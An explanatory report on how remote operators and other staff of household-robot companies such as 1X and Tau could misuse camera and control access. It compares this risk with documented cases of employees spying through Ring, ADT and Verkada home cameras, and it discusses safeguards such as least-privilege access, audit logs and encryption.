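# Insider misuse of remote camera and control access to household robots

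## How people outside the home see through and move a household robot

Companies have recently begun to sell household robots with arms, hands and legs, or send them out by the hour, to vacuum floors, wipe counters and fold laundry. Few of these robots can do all of this alone. For the parts that software cannot yet manage, a person in another building looks through the robot's cameras and moves its body, often using a virtual-reality (VR) headset. This is called teleoperation, and the person who drives or supervises the robot is the operator. A session is one bounded period in which a named operator is connected to one robot.

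During a session, the operator has live access, meaning they can see the sensor feed or command the robot in real time. Other people at the company and its contractors later work with stored footage, which is the video and sensor data the company keeps for support, evidence or AI training. All of these people are insiders because their jobs give them valid access to the robot, its live feed or its recordings. Insider misuse is using that access for purposes outside the job.

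### The loop from camera to motor

Teleoperation is a loop that repeats many times a second, beginning with the robot's sensors. NEO, a humanoid robot from the Californian company 1X, has two fisheye cameras, whose very wide lenses take in much of a room at once. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists them at 8.85 megapixels and 90 frames a second. Robots from Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, have cameras on the head and both wrists, according to KTVU's local television report *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*.

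Software compresses the robot's video and sends it over Wi-Fi or a mobile network to the operator's station, where a headset displays it as a first-person view. If the robot has two cameras side by side, each eye can receive its own image, which restores some sense of depth. The equipment then measures the operator's movements. 1X's operators wear a Quest 3, a consumer headset made by Meta, and hold two motion controllers, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

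In such systems, the headset usually tracks each controller's position and orientation, using three numbers for each. Software then looks for a set of joint angles that would bring the robot's hand to the matching position and orientation. NEO's arms have seven joints each, one more than those six numbers require, so several postures can satisfy the same command and the software must pick one. The system then sends the joint angles back over the network to the motors. Tau uses a similar method for chores such as making beds and folding laundry. A human pilot performs the motions and sensors pass them to the robot to copy, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an *MIT Technology Review* reporter's account of hiring the service.

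On Tau's robots, AI handles balance and motor control while the operator steers, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Maxam (2026) reported in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that the operator also decides when to let the robot do a task by itself and when to take over. During a Tau visit, the operator watches video of the whole clean, even while the AI is vacuuming by itself.

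Remote control is still clumsy. A headset conveys no sense of touch, and Road to VR's reviewer compared the work to pouring wine with numb hands, probably with a network delay as well. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reported that in an early press trial, a NEO under human control took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Tau's robot stalled repeatedly on its first visit to the *MIT Technology Review* reporter. A co-founder, Cornelia Weinzierl, blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment.

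While an operator controls the robot, Tau logs the video, depth and spatial data, the robot's telemetry (readings from its own systems) and every motion the operator enters, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026). Engineers can match these records by time and train a model to predict what a competent operator would do from what the cameras show, a technique known as imitation learning.

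### Why companies keep a person in the loop

The most obvious reason for remote operation is that the robots cannot yet reliably finish household tasks on their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concluded in a 2026 review that autonomous robots were not yet in commercial use for most household tasks. Figure, another Californian maker of humanoids, published test results in September 2026 for tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to its robots. They completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. At that rate, a customer would still have an unmade bed or an unfolded towel almost half the time unless somebody stepped in.

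In August 2026, Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot did not know how to climb stairs or where to vacuum, and that people mostly directed it. By November, Weinzierl said it could vacuum and mop without human help. The chores that still need an operator include making the bed, changing the sheets, cleaning the toilet and scrubbing the bath, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek account of a Reuters report. The robot therefore depends most on a human operator in bedrooms and bathrooms, where a householder would least want one.

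A service sold as autonomous may also have remote operators, so the label alone is little guide to whether anyone is watching. PYMNTS described Gatsby, a San Francisco competitor, as running with no live human operator. Fox News' *Humanoid robot cleans first US apartment* reported the company's explanation in more detail: the robot does routine work autonomously, and remote operators can handle harder tasks.

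The other reason is training data. Robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world data from specialist collection firms, according to an industry executive cited by PYMNTS, partly because simulations still model the grasping of real objects poorly. A paid cleaning visit also produces such data, and the customer covers some of the cost. According to KTVU, Tau says on its website that the video "is the training data" and that no separate, sanitised copy exists.

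Bernt Børnich, the founder and chief executive of 1X, makes a similar case. In a podcast interview that Xataka, a Spanish technology site, summarised, he described a pyramid of data with human interventions at the top. When the model fails, an operator takes over, and Børnich said the recording is the best training material the company gets. 1X is also trying to rely less on such recordings. It said in a press release that the speed at which human operators collect data had long held humanoids back, and that its newer model learns from general video and from data that NEO gathers itself.

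It is unclear how long operators will stay. Koch told CBS News that he expected to phase them out around 2028 or 2029. Børnich expects full autonomy to become the norm but says teleoperation will "never disappear", and he uses a NEO to attend meetings at his company while he travels. Under either forecast, people will still operate household robots remotely during the robots' first years on the market.

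### NEO, a robot to own

1X opened orders for NEO on 28 October 2025. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), lists NEO at $20,000 for early buyers, with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month for subscribers, who would wait longer. A refundable $200 deposit holds a place. The robot is 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg). It has two cameras, four microphones, a speaker, and Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G connections.

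1X's NEO works autonomously by default. For a chore it does not know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through the task in Scheduled Expert Mode, while the company gathers training data. SMARTmania reported that these Experts are 1X employees working in the United States. It also reported that they can connect only after the owner has scheduled the session and let them in, and that lights on the robot's head then change colour. Owners can also pilot their own NEO from anywhere with a phone and a headset, so whoever controls the household's account has the same access.

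Outside Expert sessions, when NEO is working autonomously, it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers. 1X promises not to keep this data there. Owners can refuse to let 1X use their data to improve the product, but Børnich expects early customers to share it. In remarks quoted by Road to VR, he said that anyone who buys in 2026 is "okay with that social contract", because the company cannot make the product better without the data.

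It is unclear whether any customer has a NEO at home yet. Xataka described the robot as already on sale to the public, and CBS News listed it among humanoids that companies were starting to roll out. "On sale" seems to mean that 1X takes deposits. Market Business News, writing in the autumn of 2026, found the company still accepting pre-orders and treated its delivery dates as plans. SMARTmania reported that production began at a factory in Hayward, California, at the end of April 2026, that 1X gave its own employees priority for the first weeks' robots, to try at home, and that some American customers were due to receive theirs before the end of the year. None of these accounts documents a delivery to a paying customer. As of early December 2026, it is most likely that NEOs do work in homes, mainly those of 1X staff, and that customer deliveries are imminent or have barely begun.

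### Tau, a robot that visits

Tau opened its robot home-cleaning service to the San Francisco public, by invitation, in late July 2026. Staff bring the robot to the customer's door and take it away afterwards. The launch price was $30 an hour. By November, according to Newsroom America, Tau was charging $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots or $100 for a single visit. Maxam still reported $30 in December but took that figure from an earlier television report, so the November prices are probably current. According to Maxam, Tau also lists Los Angeles as a service area.

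Koch told KTVU that Tau had eight humanoids, most of them in use for development, and by November the company had completed a couple of hundred cleanings. One trained operator controls each robot from Tau's premises in San Francisco and sees the live feed for the whole visit. PYMNTS reported that all the operators are employees who have passed a background check. The robot's microphones are off, so the operator can talk to people in the home through its speaker but cannot hear them.

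Koch wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. Even if each visit took one robot only an hour, that would require 1,000 operator-hours a week, or about 25 full-time operators. Sending two robots to each visit would double that to about 50. A start-up can know its first few operators personally, but this will be harder with 50, some of them newly hired.

### Who can watch, and who can drive

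The operator is the most visible of several insiders. Most of their roles can be identified from Tau's disclosures, as reported by KTVU and The Gadgeteer.

| Role | Live feed | Stored footage | Control of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, throughout the visit | Not needed for driving | Yes |
| Supervisor | Possible at an operator's station | Yes, after a complaint or a fault | Possible, by taking over a station |
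| Support agent | Not needed for the job | Yes, after a complaint or a fault | No |
| Engineer | Not needed for routine work | Yes, for training and development | Not routinely |
| Data labeller | No | Yes, view only | No |
| Cloud contractor | No | Holds and processes the files | No |

A data labeller marks up recorded images so that a model can train on them, and Tau uses an outside vendor for this work. The entries on live access for supervisors and engineers are partly inference. Tau says its live feed reaches only an operator station inside its own facility, but somebody must be able to step in when an operator falls ill or a robot misbehaves, and an engineer who maintains the control software could in principle send commands through it. Job descriptions and technical permissions often differ, and what a dishonest employee can do depends on the permissions. The delivery crew also belong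 on the list because they know the address and have been to the door, though they may never see the video.

Live and stored access carry different dangers. A live operator can act inside a home but sees only one at a time, while someone with stored footage cannot move anything but can replay a scene, copy it and look through many homes in an afternoon. Tau keeps footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion, does not blur faces, and lets staff access saved video from outside the facility.

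### Five kinds of misuse

Hackers, who have no valid access and must break in, are a real risk to these robots. In the week Tau launched, the U.S. Federal Communications Commission barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoids over unpatched security flaws, and Tau builds on hardware from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Fixing every such flaw would not change an insider's access, because the insider logs in with a valid account.

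The five ways insiders might misuse that account include voyeurism, stalking and leaking. Voyeurism is watching people in private moments, live or on a recording, out of curiosity or for sexual gratification. Stalking is repeatedly using access to track one person, including when they are at home, who visits and where they sleep. It requires knowing whose home the robot is in, which a delivery crew certainly knows but a labeller may not. Leaking is passing images or details to people with no right to them, such as friends in a chat group or a buyer.

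A remote operator could steal information or goods. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that a robot's cameras could pick up receipts and bills, and a bill may show an account number. Goods are harder to steal from another building, but an operator could learn where valuables are kept and perhaps let an accomplice in, since 1X promises that its robot can open the door to guests from the first day. Tau refuses jobs that involve cash or medication, which removes some of the temptation.

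Physical harm means using the robot's body to injure a person or animal, or to damage the home. Goldberg warns of accidental harm from humanoids, which are heavy, can fall and thrash about as they get up, and have grippers that can pinch. An operator could use the same weight and grippers to cause harm deliberately.

A camera fixed to a wall allows the first three kinds of misuse, and theft of any information in view, but it shows only the spot where its owner pointed it. A robot can move between rooms. NEO walks at 1.4 metres a second, and three joints in its neck let the operator turn its head towards anything of interest. A camera on a robot's wrist can go inside a cupboard or under a bed. With the robot's hands, an operator can also turn over an envelope lying face down or open a closed drawer. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* raised the prospect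 of a "remote-controlled ransack", though robots this slow would take a long time to do it.

However, someone has to be there to see it. Tau requires an adult to be home for the whole visit and lets anyone present stop the robot. 1X, by contrast, advertises that NEO's owner can set a list of chores, go out, and come back to a cleaner home.

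## Three positions on who should be trusted with live access

People who build, regulate or buy household robots disagree about who should have live access to the camera and controls. Some would accept a trained stranger on much the same terms as a cleaner. Others expect a few operators to misuse their access, and want the company to use technical controls to restrict and monitor its staff. The strictest view is that nobody outside the household should see the feed, even if the robot can then do less. In practice the views overlap. Tau, for example, presents its operators as vetted employees and also restricts the live feed to its own building.

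### The operator as a vetted cleaner

Supporters of the robots point out that people already give up some privacy every time they call a housekeeper, an electrician or a plumber, an argument summarised in BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Børnich goes further. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that NEO is safer than a human cleaner because 1X monitors all its operators, as Coacci reported in *Not even blue-collar jobs are safe from automation* (2025). Operators work on company equipment that can record everything they see and do, while a cleaner alone in a flat has no supervisor present.

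NEO's owner also agrees to each session and can end it at any time, according to BGR. Børnich says customers choose how much data to share, and that the robot is more useful to those who share more. In remarks quoted by Road to VR, he contrasted Big Brother, who monitors you, with a big sister, who helps you, and likened 1X to the big sister.

Asked about security, Koch told CBS News that Tau has "full control" over the data because it owns the cameras, the network and the computers. Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in when booking, and the customer can mark any other room, area or object as off limits. According to KTVU, the company also promises never to use facial recognition or match faces across visits. Tau says it has to record because it knows no other way to reach autonomy than learning from real work in real homes.

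Trade journalist Crowe (2025) made the fullest argument for teleoperation as a business in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*. Crowe urged 1X to sell NEO as a body for remote workers, who would operate fleets of robots in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities from miles away, and argued that subscriptions would bring in money long before the robots could work alone. Crowe accepted that cameras and microphones create risks even with vetted operators and encrypted data, and wanted 1X to tell customers plainly when a person is in control.

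Some customers need the help more than others. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation backed a project at Willow Garage, a Californian robotics laboratory, to let one remote operator assist several household robots. The project's stated aims included helping older adults stay in familiar housing at lower cost. A reader who replied to Crowe's article described the same need, writing that at his age waiting was not an option. Someone who can no longer bend to load a dishwasher, and who refuses help from a remote stranger, may have to let a stranger into the kitchen or leave the dishes unwashed.

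Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the driverless-car company Cruise who is now developing a home robot, expects customers to get over their privacy concerns. Crowe reported that he compared the situation to Airbnb and Uber, which raised privacy worries from the start but became ordinary anyway. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because an Uber passenger knows the driver's name and number plate, and popularity is poor evidence of safety.

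Early opinion about NEO is also less favorable than Vogt's comparison suggests. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a remotely controllable robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy, 409 were unsure but liked the thought of a robot housekeeper, and only 48 were happy about the training. TechRadar's followers are probably keener on gadgets than most people.

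### Limiting and watching the staff

A background check covers only an applicant's past, so security engineers also plan for the employee who passes it and later becomes curious, resentful or short of money. Suppose, for illustration, that each operator has a 1% chance of abusing their access in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 operators, the chance of at least one abuser is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 500 operators, it is over 99%. Better screening would lower the 1%, but a large enough workforce would still almost certainly include someone who abuses their access.

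Engineers try to limit what any one person can do. They give each employee only the access their current task needs, a rule called least privilege, and keep an audit log of who opened what, when and for what stated reason. An operator might be able to connect only to their assigned robot, and only during the booked hour. A support agent might need a complaint number to open a recording.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, reasoned along these lines in its 2023 case against Ring, a home-camera company whose staff had watched customers' videos. It blamed Ring for giving people access that their jobs did not require. Consent and contracts also failed to protect households that tested Roomba robot vacuum cleaners in 2020. Photographs from the tests reached closed social-media groups even though the contracts forbade sharing, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení,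 zalévání i úklid*.

Supporters of this approach can accept everything that Børnich and Koch say about vetting and consent and still ask what happens if one operator ignores the rules. Tau tells its operators before each visit which rooms the customer has excluded. An honest operator will follow this instruction, but to stop a dishonest one, the software would have to block the command to enter those rooms.

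The approach has two weaknesses. The supervisors and administrators who check the logs are insiders too, and the company decides what to record, who reads it and what to tell the customer. Watching is also hard to police, because an operator who watches somebody in a dressing gown while wiping a counter may send the same commands as one who is only wiping it.

### Keeping outsiders off the feed

The most direct way to prevent misuse of a robot's video is to process it on the robot, which turns the camera images into movements and then discards them, so nobody else receives them. 1X's NEO has a powerful computer for its size, listed on the product page at up to 2,070 trillion low-precision calculations a second. However, the battery stores 842 watt-hours and is supposed to last four hours, so the motors and the computer have to share about 210 watts on average.

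The software also requires a lot of computation. In January 2026, 1X introduced a model that generates a short video of how a task should look and then converts it into movements. According to SMARTmania, the model needs 12 seconds of computation to plan five seconds of motion and still has trouble with pouring and drawing. Companies therefore have a reason to move this work to larger computers outside the home, and 1X already sends some sensor data to its servers while NEO works autonomously.

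Members of the household could also control the robot remotely themselves, as NEO already allows. That might suit a daughter helping her father from another city, or someone who wants to check that the back door is locked, but it is a poor way to clean. Richard Foulds, another reader who replied to Crowe, objected that remote cleaning takes as long as ordinary cleaning and so defeats the purpose. It may take much longer, since NEO was slow in its press trial. Owner-only control also leaves a risk of stalking, because a controlling partner, or a former partner who still knows the password, can watch through the household's account.

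End-to-end encryption protects video that leaves the house. The camera scrambles the recording with a key that only the owner's devices hold, so the company's servers can store and forward the files but its staff cannot view them. Apple built its home-camera recording service this way, and Ring added end-to-end encryption as an option in 2021. On a household robot, it could stop support agents, engineers, data labellers and cloud contractors from viewing the video.

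Encryption cannot keep the video from the operator who is controlling the robot, because the operator's headset needs a key to display it throughout the session. A company could issue a key that works for only one session and encrypt the recording with the householder's own key, to be opened only if the householder complains. This would protect the recording from most staff, but a dishonest operator could still watch the live video or film the display with a phone.

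Such a design would also make Tau's business unworkable. The Gadgeteer reported that Tau links its price directly to the recording, and a company cannot train a model on video it cannot decrypt. Customers who want to keep everyone out therefore have to pay more, accept a robot that learns more slowly, or wait until the robot needs no operator.

### When operators might no longer be needed

Waiting makes sense only if the wait is reasonably short. Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The longest comes from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that the robotics researcher Eduardo Sandoval cited in BOOM's *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (2026).

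| Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1X, in Coacci | NEO does most household tasks by itself | By 2026 |
| Koch, in CBS News | Tau phases out its operators | Around 2028 or 2029 |
| Goldberg, in CBS News | Robots clean homes effectively | About 2036 |
| International Federation of Robotics, in BOOM | Useful home androids are widely accepted | Perhaps the mid-2040s |
| Børnich, in Xataka | Teleoperation disappears | Never |

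The first of these dates has almost passed. According to SMARTmania, NEO's first owners will get a robot that can do only basic tasks on its own and is meant to learn the rest gradually. That is a reason to add some years to manufacturers' forecasts, including Koch's. The longest forecasts look too cautious, because AI is improving quickly and Figure's robots already finish more than half of their household trials in unfamiliar homes.

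Even very reliable robots would need people for a long time. Suppose a visit consists of five chores, and the robot has the same independent chance of completing each. At Figure's 56%, it would finish a visit unaided about one time in 18. At 99%, it would do so 95% of the time. If Tau reached its target of 1,000 cleanings a week at that higher rate, somebody would still have to connect during about 49 of them, unless the company was willing to leave the chore undone. By 2029, Koch may be able to remove the operator who watches every visit, but removing the one on call will probably take longer.

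Partial autonomy also lets one operator cover several homes, as proposed in the Willow Garage grant, once each robot needs help for only a few minutes an hour. A stranger would watch each household for less time, but each operator would have access to more households. An autonomous robot may still record, so the staff who handle stored footage would keep their access even when no operators were needed.

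Børnich's "never" is less worrying for privacy than it sounds. His example was attending company meetings, and Xataka added repairing industrial sites in remote areas. Neither use gives a company employee remote access to a customer's home. Teleoperation could continue indefinitely with owners controlling their own robots, and the strictest critics would have little to object to.

### Heaphy, the robots that strangers drove

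Willow Garage had tried remote labour before it won the 2013 grant. In 2009 one of its engineers, Tim Field, began building Heaphy, a system that let people anywhere in the world drive the laboratory's PR2 robots through a web browser. The PR2 was a wheeled, two-armed machine that weighed 200 kg, moved at a metre a second and sold for $400,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Heaphy Project*.

Field recruited his operators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They had only a keyboard and a mouse, and the delay in the connection made the robot's arms hard to steer. To help them, Field's team overlaid the video with a virtual gripper that responded at once, and the real gripper followed a moment later. New operators practised in a simulator, then drove a real robot locked in an empty room with a warning sign on the door. Those who did well could drive a robot around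 the office, but not into the bathrooms. The best operator was a young gamer in Illinois, whom Field put at the controls whenever Willow Garage gave a demonstration.

By early 2012, these workers were collecting cups and bottles around the office and had broken only a couple of glasses. Willow Garage was preparing to turn Heaphy into a separate company and was considering uses from factory work to helping people with disabilities. Staff who shared the office with the robots were less happy. Maya Cakmak, then an intern, recalled that a robot would look at you and "you'd have no idea who was on the other side". The office trial lasted less than a month, according to Newscana's *Cleaning bot operators get censored view of your home* (2014), a repost of a *New Scientist* article.

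Accounts differ on why the project ended. Newscana attributes the halt to the staff's discomfort. *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler, Huang and colleagues, 2015) says that Heaphy closed partly over privacy. Cakmak was the source for the article and a co-author of the paper, so the two accounts are not independent. Field told IEEE Spectrum that he worried about a rogue operator running amok with a PR2, and about how to stop remote workers from spying, but that his greatest doubt was commercial. The plan was to pay about $15 an hour for cleaning work, and he could not see a profit after the cost of the robot, training, installation and support. He left, and the project languished.

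Field led the project, so his account deserves the most weight. Privacy contributed to the outcome, but money probably decided it. That matters for today's companies because the economics have changed. The list price of one PR2 would have paid for more than 26,000 hours of an operator's time at Field's rate. NEO costs a twentieth as much as a PR2, though a lower price does not reduce the discomfort that Cakmak described.

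Heaphy's operators were anonymous Mechanical Turk workers who, unlike a vetted cleaner, had not been screened. Niloufar Salehi, who studied digital labour at Stanford University, told Newscana that Mechanical Turk workers had very limited rights and could lose their accounts at any time. Someone with no contract and no employer has less to lose by misbehaving than a salaried employee whose manager sits nearby, so the project is stronger evidence against using anonymous crowd workers than against using employees, as 1X and Tau do. But the people who disliked being watched were robotics laboratory staff, at work and fully dressed. Residents in their own bedrooms would probably mind more.

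Steve Cousins, who had run Willow Garage, went on to a company whose robot made deliveries to hotel guests. He kept the robot in the corridor and out of their rooms.

### How far the cleaner comparison holds

Børnich is right that a remote session can leave a far better record than a cleaner's visit. An investigator could use Tau's logs to reconstruct which drawer the robot opened. A remote operator also cannot pocket a ring, and Tau refuses keys, lockboxes and door codes, so nobody at the company has the means to enter the home later.

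Stopping a robot can be easier than asking a person to leave. According to The Gadgeteer, anyone present can end a Tau visit, but the customer loses the $30 unless the company chooses to refund it. NEO's owner can end a session in the app. Both controls depend on someone noticing a problem, which is unlikely if the owner has gone out. Koch also described a safety mode in which a Tau robot lies down, but the technician triggers it, so it offers no protection from that technician.

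The comparison is weakest on distance and anonymity. A householder meets a cleaner, can ask for references, and gets to know them somewhat over months of visits. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics* points out that people may not know whether they are dealing with a robot's remote operator or with software. Butler and colleagues suggested that distance depersonalises the relationship and may make a remote worker more worrying than one in the room, but they did not measure whether remote workers behave worse.

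Crowe wanted companies to protect operators' anonymity. This is a fair request, since an angry customer could track an operator down, but it is harder for customers to hold a nameless operator to account. A staff number that the customer can see and the company can match to a name would protect operators' identities while keeping them accountable.

A robot's cameras also make copies in the normal course of the job, whereas a dishonest cleaner has to decide to take a photograph and risks being caught. Tau's terms give the company a permanent, worldwide licence to the footage, which continues after the customer closes the account. Dismissing a cleaner ends that person's access, but a customer who leaves Tau also has to request deletion. Even if Tau deletes the recordings, it cannot remove their influence from a model it has already trained. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar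 that this kind of training is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

One operator can also reach many more homes than a cleaner can. A full-time operator making hour-long visits back to back could see up to 40 homes a week, while a cleaner who spends three hours in each home and travels between them might manage a dozen. An operator looking for an empty house, an expensive watch or a particular kind of victim therefore has more homes to choose from, even if each visit is better supervised.

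Finally, the operator and the customer may live under different laws. This is mostly a future problem for the two companies, since both now use operators in the United States. But because the work is remote, companies have a reason to hire cheaper operators abroad. The podcast host who interviewed Børnich compared NEO to a New York business whose cashier served customers by video from the Philippines, according to Xataka. Butler and colleagues listed moving night work to daytime in other time zones among the benefits of teleoperation. 1X also plans to ship NEO to other countries from 2027. If its operators stay where they are, an employee in California could be looking into a kitchen in Prague.

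The comparison therefore works better for theft than for anything involving images. A family worried about its jewellery may reasonably prefer the operator, but for a family that mainly fears someone photographing a child in the bath, a cleaner with no camera running is safer, even if the operator has passed a background check.

### Disagreements that evidence can narrow

The dispute is partly about values. Well-informed people can disagree about how much privacy to give up to have a bed made, and a parent with small children may answer differently from a man who lives alone and cannot lift a laundry basket. The dispute is also about facts, such as how often vetted employees abuse access to people's homes and whether their employers notice. Companies that sell home cameras have given staff this kind of access for years, so their history is a better guide than intuition about cleaners. What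 happens to recordings after a session is a separate matter, because the labellers and engineers who handle them may never deal with the customer.

Børnich's case also depends on whether consent gives the household real control. Owners must understand what they are approving, and people in the room must notice and understand the signal that someone is connected. There is some reason for doubt, since one woman in a survey by Butler and colleagues said she had not thought of credit cards or mail as a privacy concern until the questions mentioned them.

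The case for restricting and monitoring staff depends on whether narrow permissions and logs stop misuse, or at least expose it soon enough to matter. The case for excluding outsiders depends on how much of the camera image a robot can hide before its operator can no longer do the job, which Butler and colleagues tested with filtered video. It also matters how much damage an operator could do with the robot's arms and weight, and whether the law would apply to the person responsible.

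## What staff did with access to home security cameras

Video from internet-connected cameras in people's kitchens, nurseries and bedrooms passes through the camera company's computers, where employees can often open it. Some employees used that access to watch people undress. A federal complaint, a guilty plea and the companies' own statements describe several cases, including how long the watching lasted and who stopped it.

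### Ring, where every employee could watch

Ring, a Californian company that Amazon bought in February 2018, had sold more than a million indoor cameras by 2023. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made allegations about how Ring's staff had used these cameras. Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations, The Record reported, so no court has tested them. But they are specific, and the FTC quoted internal Ring documents.

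Until September 2017, Ring let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, watch every customer's videos. The files were unencrypted, and until that July staff could download and share them. A support agent could watch thousands of customers who had never called, and an engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could watch videos recorded in bedrooms. The employee handbook forbade misuse of data, and employees signed an agreement to the same effect, but Ring gave no privacy or security training until May 2018.

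Between June and August 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, some of them colleagues. He watched on hundreds of occasions, often for an hour or more a day, and looked for cameras that their owners had given names such as "Master Bedroom", "Master Bathroom" and "Spy Cam".

Ring's software never flagged the employee. A female colleague noticed what he was doing and told her supervisor, who replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after noticing that the man was watching just "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and dismissed him. Because Ring could review it, some record of his viewing must have existed already, but nobody had been checking it.

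Ring tightened access in stages. In September 2017 it began requiring support agents to get a customer's consent before opening a video, but hundreds of other employees and contractors kept full access. In January 2018 an employee used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her recordings. The next month Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need to see. A year later it extended the consent rule to most employees and contractors.

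Misuse continued in other forms during these changes. In February 2018 a contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised pathway into Ring's services to try to reach customers' videos. In May an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's recordings. In August 2020 a whistleblower told Ring that a former employee had given Ring devices to many people, secretly watched their videos between March 2018 and September 2019, and taken copies with him when he left.

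If the whistleblower was right, that employee continued for about seven months after the wider consent rule took effect. He may have kept the logins for the devices he gave away, in which case limiting staff permissions would not have stopped him. According to the FTC, Ring learned of all these incidents only because employees happened to report them, and the company "has no idea" how many others there were.

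### ADT, a technician who made himself a user

Ring's employees mostly used access that the company had given them, but Telesforo Aviles, a Dallas-area technician for the security company ADT, gave himself access that his job did not require. During home visits, he used a service function in ADT's Pulse home-security system to add his personal email address to customers' accounts. ADT said this let him use the customer's app as a verified user. He told some customers that he needed to add himself temporarily to "test" the system, and told others nothing.

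Aviles, an ADT technician, noted which homes had attractive women and later logged in to their cameras, where he watched naked women and couples having sex. He admitted opening roughly 200 accounts more than 9,600 times over four and a half years, an average of about 48 times per account and nearly six times a day, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, in *ADT Technician Sentenced for Hacking Home Security Footage* (2021). IAPP reported that customers' lawsuits alleged he had access for seven years and viewed one family's home almost 100 times. The figure of four and a half years is more reliable because he admitted it.

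The ADT employee was caught because a customer phoned to ask about an unfamiliar email address on the account. ADT then found that he had done the same to 220 customers, dismissed him and reported him to law enforcement (ADT, 2020). He pleaded guilty to computer fraud, and in June 2021 a federal judge sentenced him to 52 months in prison. One woman told the court that what he did was arguably more harmful than a burglary.

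Better vetting would probably not have stopped Aviles. *The Dallas Morning News*, quoted in Slashdot's *4+ Years in Prison for Home Security Worker Who Accessed Security Cameras*, described him as a senior supervisor who had worked at ADT for 17 years. He was 35 at sentencing, so he must have joined at about 18, when he had almost no adult history for a background check to cover.

ADT now emails Pulse customers whenever someone adds a user to their account. Previously, one customer had spotted an added user by chance. Technicians also give the customer a list of authorised users at the end of each visit, and the company sends an updated list every quarter. ADT said it was also changing the software to block what Aviles had done and adding automatic detection of abnormal account activity.

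Whether Aviles acted alone is less certain. ADT blamed a single technician but said in 2020 that it was still reviewing all its accounts. *Class Action Looks to Represent Non-ADT Account Holders* summarises a customer's lawsuit, which alleged that Aviles was the worst of several offenders. Prosecutors described no others, so the allegation remains unproven.

In 2021 police in Palm Beach, Florida, arrested two technicians from a smaller company that had serviced a man's home cameras. The man had cameras in every room except the bathroom and the master bedroom, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Florida Surveillance Techs Charged With Video Voyeurism* (2021). Police said one technician had watched live or recorded video five times in under a week, and the other had watched more than 600 videos in five days.

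The customer discovered the logins himself when he checked his account a week after asking the company to remove all its employees' access, according to CE Pro's *Prominent Florida Integration Firm Technicians Accused of Spying on Clients*. One technician denied watching the explicit recordings, and these reports concern charges, not convictions. If the police account is right, keeping cameras out of the master bedroom did not stop the technicians from seeing people undressed. A robot's owner who blocks its operator only from the bedroom and bathroom could have the same problem.

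A technician who installs or repairs household robots could copy Aviles's method. NEO's owner can pilot it remotely, so a technician who added himself to the owner's account might gain control of the robot's body as well as its cameras. Any robot company could cheaply copy ADT's email alert as a precaution.

### Cameras opened for sales demonstrations

Sales staff also like to have access to working cameras, because live video is more persuasive to customers than a brochure. Verkada, a Californian company that sells security cameras to businesses, schools and police departments, used the cameras in its own offices for sales demonstrations. In August 2019, a sales director took pictures of female colleagues from these cameras and posted them in a private chat channel with sexually explicit jokes, according to Vice's *Surveillance Startup Used Own Cameras to Harass Coworkers* (2020). The director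 used Verkada's face search, which finds a chosen person's face in footage.

Filip Kaliszan, Verkada's chief executive, wrote to staff that the director had misused access that "everyone on our team is afforded". Ten people belonged to the channel, but nobody reported it to human resources until February 2020. Kaliszan fined the instigator and had disciplinary talks with the others. Employees gave Vice a somewhat different account, saying that several men had to choose between leaving and giving up some of their stock, and that all stayed. Verkada dismissed three people in October, after Vice published its article.

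This happened in an office, but face search would be at least as dangerous on home footage. The Ring employee had to guess from a camera's name what it might show, whereas face search can find every recording of one woman. Tau's promise not to use facial recognition is therefore valuable if the company keeps it.

More than 100 Verkada employees, including sales staff and interns, could also view the cameras of the company's thousands of customers, three former employees told Bloomberg in a report carried by The Japan Times (2021). Giving insiders more access than they need also increases what outsiders can steal. Shortly before the report, hackers broke into one of the "Super Admin" accounts that gave this access and could see live and archived video from 150,000 cameras.

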